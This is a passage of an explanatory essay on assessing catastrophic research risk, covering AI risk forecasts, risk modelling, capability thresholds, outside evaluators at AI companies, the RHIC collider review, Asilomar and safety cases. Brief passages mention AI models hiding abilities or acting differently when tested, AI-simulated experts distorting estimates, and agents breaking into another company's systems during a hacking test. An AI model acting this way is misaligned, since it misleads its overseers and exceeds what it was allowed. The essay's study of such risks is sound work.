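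Most of these objections suggest that 5% was too low, but Carlsmith also worried that it might be too high. The story struck him as one very specific way the future could go, and specific stories about the future are usually wrong. The people he discussed it with most were also his friends and colleagues, many of whom he knew because they were worried about AI. Nobody knows how large any of these biases are, so correcting the 5% by a fixed factor would be a mistake.

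### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Asking many people reduces the influence of any one person's mood or friends, but the group's median answers may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superhuman AI, and the chance that such an AI, if built, causes extinction. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, which seems to imply a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median estimate of extinction by this route is 9%.

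Estimates also depend on how a question is worded. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. In a survey a year earlier, the first date had been 2060. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% on one version of the question. Beard and colleagues had singled out an earlier survey in this series as better designed than most, so these inconsistencies aren't simply a result of careless work.

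Forecasting tournaments add incentives and discussion. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have exceptionally good records at predicting near-term events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments. They could win prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

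The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. AI specialists put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The organisers counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, so a scenario in which humanity permanently lost power but survived didn't count. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

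By 2025 some of the short-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%, to the actual outcomes on three tests of AI systems and on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction as well. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. People with better scores weren't noticeably more or less worried about extinction. The AI questions were also mainly about how fast the technology would improve, which corresponds to the first of Carlsmith's premises. Someone who underestimated that speed could still be right that people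 will be able to control capable AI.

The misses imply that anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should raise it. It is much harder to check whether the new estimate is right. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' advantage shrank considerably for questions more than 12 months ahead, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

### From test scores to estimated harm

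Forecasters in a tournament can reach a number by any reasoning they like. Risk modelling is an attempt to make them show the pathway. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps, which they developed mainly for cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Established lists of these gave 560 combinations, which Murray and colleagues cut down to the most plausible and important.
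2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, normally its scores on standard sets of tasks (benchmarks).
5. Ask experts how each part of the scenario would change if attackers had a system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
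6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, and does $5 million of damage. The expected damage is

50 × 4 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) × $5 million = $60 million a year.

Now suppose AI brings in 25 more groups, raises the attempts to six a year and the success rates to 60%, 60% and 40%, and increases the damage to $6 million. The expected damage becomes

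75 × 6 × (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) × $6 million ≈ $389 million a year.

No factor rose by more than half, but the total is more than six times as large. A test of only one stage of the attack would miss most of the increase.

Experts give ranges instead of single values, so a computer simulation picks a value at random from each range, giving more weight to the values the experts think likely, and multiplies them to get one possible total. After thousands of repetitions, the totals show how likely the damage is to exceed, say, $1 billion.

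For step 5, the experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would catch bad figures. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This shows that he read them carefully, but one expert spotting planted errors is little evidence that the other nine figures were right.

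In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published an example from biology with real estimates. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. The indicator was whether an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical virology problems. If one could, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. That is an increase from about one epidemic in 330 years to one in 67, or at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. With safeguards on the AI systems and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

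Most of the experts thought no AI system would reach that level before 2030, but testers found that one already had. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already 1.5% a year. Some of them might have changed that figure on hearing the news, because a system that arrives early might also be less useful in a real laboratory than they had imagined. The estimate also concerns an epidemic far smaller than one that could threaten the species, so it would be only the first factor in calculating the risk of extinction.

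### Open problems in AI risk modelling

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list what AI risk models still lack. The most basic problem is that nobody can check the models against outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with the record of floods, but the catastrophes these models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them.

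Another weakness is that any list of scenarios leaves some out, so the total may be only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two precautions, but assessors need an upper bound to show that a system is safe. The problem is worst for loss of control, where assessors have no past cases to help them decide what to list.

Most models also treat their factors as independent, which is rarely realistic. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five factors have ten pairs that could be linked, and ten factors have 45. Jackson, Raman and others had earlier proposed using Bayesian networks, which can represent these links. But a network needs a probability for every combination of an event's causes, which means 32 probabilities for five yes-or-no causes and 1,024 for ten. When data are this scarce, the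 added probabilities may just be guesses.

Even the comparison with a world without AI is becoming harder. As attackers start to use AI routinely, often without anyone knowing, incident records no longer show what they could have done without it. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as virology are rare, so some researchers use language models to simulate them. This is inexpensive, but the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is being assessed, and a more capable one might have an incentive to distort them.

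Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models that make different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree on which precaution would reduce it most, and that may be all a decision-maker needs. Agreement is reassuring only if the models really are different. If their builders all worked from the same list of scenarios, any scenario missing from the list will be missing from every model. Researchers can also test parts of a model. For example, they can run a controlled trial to measure how much an AI system helps novices with one stage of an attack, then compare the result with the experts' predictions.

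### Capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided these difficulties by using capability thresholds, which don't require anyone to estimate the probability of an attack. For instance, a company might promise to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon.

The first uses of two such thresholds show how much depends on the wording. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. The company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

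Both decisions were precautions. They show that the companies' tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, but they don't prove that the models had them. When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, it should say whether it has demonstrated the ability or was only unable to rule it out.

Even a demonstrated ability is only one part of a pathway. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model. To get from a score to a risk, an assessor still has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, what else they would need, and how often the safeguards would stop them. In the biological example, the experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. For loss of control, an ability that crosses a threshold might satisfy the first of Carlsmith's premises and leave the other five open.

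A threshold may also guard against harm far smaller than extinction. California's law on advanced AI, for example, requires developers to set and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model could easily pose a risk of that size without creating any route to human extinction.

A model that stays below every threshold may still be unsafe. Testers may not have found the best way to draw out an ability, or the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Murray and colleagues point out that abilities that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. A model that falls just short of the thresholds for hacking, persuasion and working without supervision might worry someone who considered all three at once, but a company that checks them one at a time would have no reason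 to act.

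## Who should make the assessment, and how openly?

The people who best understand a potentially dangerous line of research usually want it to continue. They may have built their careers on it and could lose those careers if it is found to be dangerous. Outsiders have less to lose, but they may not know where to look for risks, and some have interests of their own, such as a rival project or a reputation for raising alarms.

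### How Brookhaven reviewed its own collider

In 1999 *Scientific American* described the plans for RHIC, and worried readers wrote in. John Marburger, the director of Brookhaven, appointed four physicists to look into their concerns. Kapusta (2008) describes them in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. Robert Jaffe and Frank Wilczek were theorists, and Jaffe had helped to develop the theory of strange matter. Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss were experimentalists, and Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an earlier Brookhaven accelerator. Few people knew more about the subject. But Busza also led one of RHIC's experiments, and Wilczek had already told the magazine's readers that a doomsday scenario was "not plausible".

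Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, later objected that the four had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead. Kapusta, a physicist himself, replies that as far as he knows the two experimentalists had never belonged to the same collaboration, the two theorists had never written a paper together, and physicists love attacking each other's work. These are good reasons to expect the four to catch one another's mistakes, but they don't answer Posner's objection, because rivals can still all want the experiments to go ahead.

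The committee's worst mistake was in explaining what its figures meant. The first version of the review called a bound of about 1 in 10,000 comfortable and described Dar and colleagues' bound as 100 million times lower than needed for safety. Kent pointed out that a bound 100 million times higher than theirs would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years.

He later guessed that such good physicists had slipped because the Moon's survival seemed more reassuring than it was. On their most cautious assumptions, if disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. So its survival rules out a near-certain disaster but not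 a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

After Kent's criticism, the committee withdrew its reassuring descriptions and wrote that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but he objected to how Brookhaven handled the change. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven didn't seek authorisation again or tell the public that the case had changed, and in April 2003 its website still sent readers to the original. His complaint seems fair even if RHIC was perfectly safe, and even though officials might well have accepted the revised case, which relied more on theory.

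Kent was partly an insider. He is a theoretical physicist, and CERN gave him some financial support while he wrote his critique. He knew enough physics to follow the argument and was also willing to ask how people in other fields judge risk.

### Red teams and a catastrophic-risks board

In 2000 the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that Brookhaven appoint two teams. A blue team would try to assess the danger objectively, while a red team would make a genuine effort to prove that the experiments were dangerous. Members of a red team don't have to believe the experiments are dangerous. They succeed by finding a flaw in the safety argument, so they have a reason to keep looking when others would stop.

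In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner suggested that Congress consider a law requiring a federal board to review all research projects in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project it found to pose an undue risk to human survival.

Kapusta accepts this as a legitimate point of view, though most scientists do not share it. In court, each side argues only for itself, and a side that argues badly can lose even if it is right. He can see why a lawyer would want two opposing camps, and he notes that Dar and colleagues had already found a loophole in the argument about the Moon. But he knows of no professional physicist who truly worries that a collider could end the world. The main lesson he draws is that physicists must learn to explain their work honestly and seriously.

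Better explanations would not have been enough at Brookhaven, because the experts had misjudged their own figures. Calogero's red team and Posner's board would work better together. A red team can nearly always think of some far-fetched route to disaster, so someone has to judge whether it is credible. A board could do that, but it would need a red team or something similar to tell it what the laboratory had missed. The board might also be too cautious, because people would blame it for a disaster but not for a missed discovery. An American board would have had no authority over CERN.

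### Converted insiders and hired outsiders

The warning about mirror bacteria was easier to believe because it came partly from scientists who had once hoped to build them. This is hard to copy, since nobody can appoint a panel knowing that its members will change their minds.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific to carry out the US gain-of-function study. Gryphon had no flu experiments of its own to protect, although the NIH funded work of this kind. But even an independent assessor can't do much without data, and few laboratories had recorded their staff's mistakes.

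### What outsiders may see inside AI companies

AI companies have the opposite problem, because they have plenty of evidence about their most advanced models but keep most of it private. They largely assess the models themselves and let outsiders check parts of the work. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the model may already have done harm inside the company. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo would benefit from greater access, but its arguments for that access are good.

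Some outsiders received more information. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that their work at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Evaluators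 who depend on invitations can feel this pressure even if a company never threatens them, because they know they may not be invited again.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access". Both companies then signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation without setting out how it should work.

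The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

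In October Anthropic gave METR much more access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Newer evaluators get less access, and one of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

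METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was evidently free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

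Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* without redactions, although METR's older terms allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review. They had based it only on the company's internal risk report. When reviewers get deeper access, the company has more to redact, so the public may get a better-informed conclusion but be less able to check it.

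OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this is far less than Altman promised. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

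Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, said Altman had overpromised and the company was quietly abandoning the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Korbak seems right that the terms fall short of the promise, although they offer much more than a test of the finished model. The evaluators' most valuable right may be the right to describe what they couldn't see, because it lets readers judge how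 far to trust the conclusions. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and no law requires the companies to continue these arrangements.

### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety evidence. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Only the first reason concerns an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The two reasons can be hard to separate. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding that information protects the company's business, but it might also slow a dangerous race, and readers who can't see the missing passages can't tell which reason mattered more.

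Information can be hazardous because it provides a method, as the mousepox paper did, or because it shows a hostile reader which idea is worth pursuing. A good safety assessment can therefore be a hazard itself. But secrecy makes assessments harder to check. LA-602, the report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, was once freely available online. Kent found that by 2003 the Los Alamos library no longer permitted access because of a government directive, which he assumed was a response to the September 2001 attacks. Anyone without a copy could no longer check the best-known argument that the atmosphere had been safe.

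Even careful people can make bad decisions about hazardous information if each of them decides alone. Suppose ten laboratories discover the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 90% chance of realising this. The chance that all ten hold back is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes, and one is enough. The outcome depends on whichever laboratory is most optimistic, not on what most of them think. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It applies just as much to doing a dangerous experiment as to publishing one.

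If the laboratories vote instead and publish only when at least six agree, the chance of publication falls to about 1 in 7,000. Real laboratories share many blind spots, so a vote would help less than that. But if every laboratory has a veto, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial publication, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. A scientist who finds something dangerous should therefore consult others who know the field before publishing. If an important result looks easy and nobody has published it, others may have found it and chosen not to publish it.

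### Open publication or restricted review

Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues discussed mirror bacteria privately with specialists for nearly three years before they published. They then chose to be very open. In their paper (Adamala et al.), they asked for more scrutiny of their findings and said they wanted scientists, funders and governments to discuss the danger while there was still time to avoid it.

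There were good reasons to publish the assessment of mirror life openly. The idea was already old, and a hostile reader would still have needed many years and a lot of money to make a mirror bacterium. The main precaution is not to build one, which works only if everyone who might build one knows about the danger. Publication also produced useful criticism, including the ecological models that other researchers published in May 2026.

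In the 1970s, by contrast, physicists assessed a possible risk in private. Some feared that the Bevalac, an accelerator in Berkeley, might create super-dense matter that would swallow the Earth. Kapusta recounts that a committee of seven met privately for a day and a half in 1978 and unanimously agreed that this would not happen. Its one-page report never circulated widely, and the laboratory director's office later found no record of it. In 1993 two physicists mentioned the closed meetings in a magazine article. The FBI then put them on a watch list of possible targets for the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists. The secrecy hid the committee's argument from critics, but the story still came out and sounded worse than it was.

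Whether to publish information should depend on how soon a reader could act on it, how much it adds to what they could already find, and how many people need it to prevent harm. An easy way to make an existing virus deadlier, for example, could be used soon and would add a lot to what readers could already find. In such a case, reviewers should publish their conclusion and general reasoning, and show the method only to a few people who need it to check the work.

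### The public and the experts

Hardly anyone has a say in the risk of a global catastrophe, which everyone bears. Kent objects that the acceptable level of risk at RHIC depended on the personal standards of scientists the managers chose to consult. Those standards may differ from the public's and from those of risk specialists. He thinks policy should follow the majority's view of how much future lives matter.

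Posner points out that ordinary people have no intuitive sense of subatomic forces or cell processes, and that too few lawyers and judges are comfortable with such subjects. A public vote on whether strangelets carry a negative charge would be worthless. But physicists have no special knowledge of how many expected deaths a discovery is worth. Experts should therefore estimate the risk, and the public or its representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

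The division isn't perfect, because choosing how cautious an assumption should be is partly a value judgement. The bounds that physicists drew from the Moon's survival, for example, depended on which natural collisions they counted. Experts should therefore give the result under each assumption instead of choosing one for everybody. A panel of citizens who had several days to question the experts could probably weigh these results better than people answering an opinion poll. The panel would still leave out most of the people at risk, who live in other countries.

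### A defensible review

The panel for a serious review should include specialists from the field, scientists from neighbouring disciplines, a professional risk analyst and someone who understands deliberate misuse. People with no stake in the answer should hold most of the votes. The review could then go as follows:

1. A government agency or national academy appoints the panel and pays it from a fund to which the whole field contributes. Members declare their jobs, grants and shares, and anything they have already said in public about the danger.
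2. A public body decides how much risk would be tolerable before anyone knows the result, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit it.
3. The researchers write the case for safety and hand over their evidence. The panel can speak privately to any employee.
4. A red team gets the same evidence and enough time to attack the case. It has to describe a possible pathway to catastrophe, since general doubt applies to everything.
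5. The panel reaches a judgement and publishes it with any dissenting opinions. A security specialist with no commercial stake decides on redactions, and the panel explains how far its conclusions depend on the missing evidence.
6. If the panel or the researchers later withdraw an important claim, the authorisation lapses until the body that granted it has reconsidered.

This would be far too slow for ordinary research, so it makes sense only for work with several of the features that call for a full assessment. It should also begin years before the dangerous step, as Kent recommends. Brookhaven's committee was still working in the summer of 1999, when the collider was already receiving its first beams.

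## What does an analysis of safe practice consist of?

An analysis of safe practice explains how researchers will keep a dangerous line of work from doing harm, and why anyone should believe them. It has eight parts:

1. Define the activity and the loss to be prevented. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards that are good enough against that loss may be far too weak against extinction.
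2. List the pathways to the loss, including theft and misuse as well as accidents.
3. Assign barriers to each pathway. It is best to remove the hazard altogether, perhaps by using a harmless organism instead. Otherwise, each barrier should make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. Give evidence that each barrier works, preferably from tests under the conditions in which people would need it.
5. Look for weaknesses that several barriers share, which could lead to a common-cause failure.
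6. State the remaining risk, and name the person who accepts it.
7. Decide in advance what will reopen the analysis, such as a larger experiment, a more capable AI model or a barrier that fails a test.
8. Report incidents and near misses to people who can change the rules.

Molecular biologists worked out much of this in the 1970s, when they had almost no data on the hazard they were trying to contain.

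### From a cancelled experiment to Asilomar

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a student of Paul Berg at Stanford, began working to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that she took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory the following summer. The plan alarmed Robert Pollack, who worked there. According to *The Dna Dilemma* in Invention and Technology, SV40 was known to cause tumours in mice and could turn human cells cancerous. Nobody knew what would happen if bacteria carrying its genes escaped, and Berg put the experiment off.

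By 1974, joining DNA from different organisms had become much easier. That July, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that joined DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the halt as voluntary and widely accepted.

The main question at Asilomar in February 1975 was whether to end it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that the participants wanted most of the work to go ahead with safeguards. Every experiment should include containment in its design, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels:

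| Estimated risk | Example | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Ordinary hygiene, such as no eating in the laboratory |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes, if the result seems no more harmful | Restricted entry, and safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Copying pieces of primate DNA, which might contain unknown viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, and weakened bacteria |
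| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous for any laboratory then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

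The scientists only had to rank experiments from less to more worrying, without estimating any probabilities. They admitted that even ranking would be difficult and intuitive at first. Since a wrong ranking could leave a dangerous experiment with weak containment, they recommended starting with stricter protection and adjusting it as they learned more. They also called for regular reassessment, because nobody could foresee every experiment the new methods would allow.

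### Bacteria that can't live outside the laboratory

Berg and colleagues expected the greatest protection to come from biological barriers, meaning bacteria that can't survive in nature and carriers of DNA that can't spread to other bacteria. These barriers still work after an accident such as a dropped flask, while air locks and safety cabinets depend on people using them properly.

When the conference met, researchers were still developing the special strains. Participants thought the strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers test them rigorously before relying on them.

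Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the best-known strain, χ1776. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, and bile salts like those in the gut killed it. The 1976 rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required that no more than about 1 in 100 million cells of such a strain survive under natural conditions. χ1776 was so delicate that many researchers had trouble growing it even in the laboratory.

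A survival limit set per cell can sound safer than it is. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so 10 litres hold about 10¹³. If the whole culture spilled and 1 in 100 million bacteria survived, 100,000 would remain. That is a good reason to treat large cultures as more dangerous, as Berg and colleagues did.

### The polyoma experiments

The original fear was that gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA would infect people. An NIH team tested a version of this with polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice. The team put the complete viral genome into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The results, published in 1979, showed that mice given bacteria carrying a single copy of the genome did not become infected.

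A negative result is convincing only if the test could have detected the danger. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) therefore measured the effects of viral DNA without bacteria. Injected DNA could infect mice, though it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus. The average infective dose by injection was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, stayed healthy. So the animals were sensitive enough to reveal an infection, and swallowing the DNA was far less dangerous than having it injected.

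The historian Susan Wright has accused the scientists of designing the tests to reassure the public. According to Grist, one participant called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology" in the transcript of a planning meeting. Another thought that testing known pathogens made more scientific sense but was politically unwise. Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours, and that these results never appeared in a major journal. The last claim seems too strong, since the team published tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* that September.

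Wright's criticism affects how widely the mouse results apply, but not the results themselves. The experiments were good evidence about one feared pathway, in which gut bacteria deliver a tumour virus, but little evidence about a bacterium that makes a toxin or spreads through soil. A test with a known pathogen might have been more informative about the worst cases, but also more dangerous.

The polyoma results can't have been the only reason the NIH relaxed its rules, because it had begun to do so before the papers came out, with a major revision in December 1978. It then revised the rules roughly every three months, and by the early 1980s most experiments with laboratory strains of *E. coli* needed only light precautions. Years of work without a known illness caused by recombinant DNA also reassured people, although that is weak evidence about rare disasters.

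### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited it to accidental hazards, leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Critics have objected ever since that the scientists turned a broad public question into a technical one that they could answer themselves. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's wider implications as still controversial.

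The narrow agenda was practical, because a few days was enough to agree on air locks and weakened bacteria but probably not on the future of human heredity. Omitting weapons is harder to defend in a safety analysis. The Soviet Union was then secretly beginning to use genetic engineering in its weapons programme, and developing a strain that can't survive outdoors doesn't stop someone else from making one that can. An analysis may leave misuse out, but it should then state that its conclusion covers only accidents.

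### Confining gene drives by several independent means

An altered gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring, and it usually dies out if it doesn't benefit the animal. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all the offspring inherit it, so a few escaped insects could in principle change a whole wild population. The bacteria of the 1970s were safe because they were too weak to spread, but a gene drive has to spread to be useful.

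In 2015, 27 researchers, including Kevin Esvelt and several others who had built gene drives, proposed in *Science* that laboratories confine such experiments in more than one way. They described four kinds of barrier:

- Physical barriers, such as sealed cages and several doors.
- Ecological barriers, such as keeping tropical mosquitoes where the climate would kill any that escaped.
- Reproductive barriers, such as using a laboratory strain that can't breed with wild animals.
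- Molecular barriers. Researchers can put the drive's parts in different places in the genome, so that one of them passes on only in the ordinary way and eventually disappears. They can also aim the drive at an artificial DNA sequence that no wild animal has.

A second safeguard helps little if the same mistake can defeat both, as when a careless worker leaves two doors open. An artificial target sequence still works as a safeguard if an insect escapes, so combining it with a sealed cage gives much better protection. But the researcher has to check that the sequence is missing from wild populations and that nobody has used the wrong strain.

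### A safety case for a hypothetical experiment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives become claims, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough to support them. The scope is the setting in which the argument holds.

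Suppose a laboratory wants to grow a soil bacterium that it has engineered to digest plastic. The loss to prevent is the bacterium becoming established outdoors. The main claim is that in one building, over one year and with flasks of at most a billion cells, the chance of this is below 1 in 5,000. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
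| Live cells rarely leave the room | Staff heat every flask enough to kill the bacteria before removing it | Tough test spores die in every run of the steriliser | Somebody carries out a flask that never went into the steriliser |
| Cells that do leave can't grow | They need a nutrient that occurs only in the laboratory | None of 3 trillion cells grew without it | Other microbes in soil might supply a substitute |
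| No single fault defeats both barriers | One depends on heat and the other on the cells' diet | A reviewer traced every shared person, tool and supply | A mislabelled tube contains a strain that needs no special nutrient |
| Staff would notice an escape in time | They test the drains and nearby soil each week | In drills, they found a harmless marker strain | The bacteria might spread where nobody takes samples |

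If none of 3 trillion cells grows, the true survival rate is 95% likely to be below about 1 in a trillion. A flask of a billion cells would then contain at most 0.001 survivors on average. If there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a live flask leaves the building, the chance that survivors get out is at most about 1 in 100,000 each year.

But suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the flask contains the wrong strain, which would survive. That adds

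0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times as much. The total is about 1 in 9,000, so the main claim holds, but the mix-up accounts for most of the remaining risk. The laboratory would gain more from checking the strain before each experiment than from testing another trillion cells. The case would need reopening if the laboratory used larger flasks, changed the strain, or found a single live cell in a drain.

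The whole case depends on the assumption that growth in a dish is a good predictor of growth in soil. The main advantage of writing the case out is that readers can find this assumption in the table and challenge it.

### The critique of AI safety cases

AI researchers began using safety cases in about 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think these researchers have adopted the name but not enough of the practice. In many AI safety cases, researchers test a finished model for dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found none. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to begin before training and continue until the company retires the model.

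They also found faults in particular arguments. One published example uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the results to the claim. A proper argument would have to rule out the possibility that the testers missed the ability or that the model hid it.

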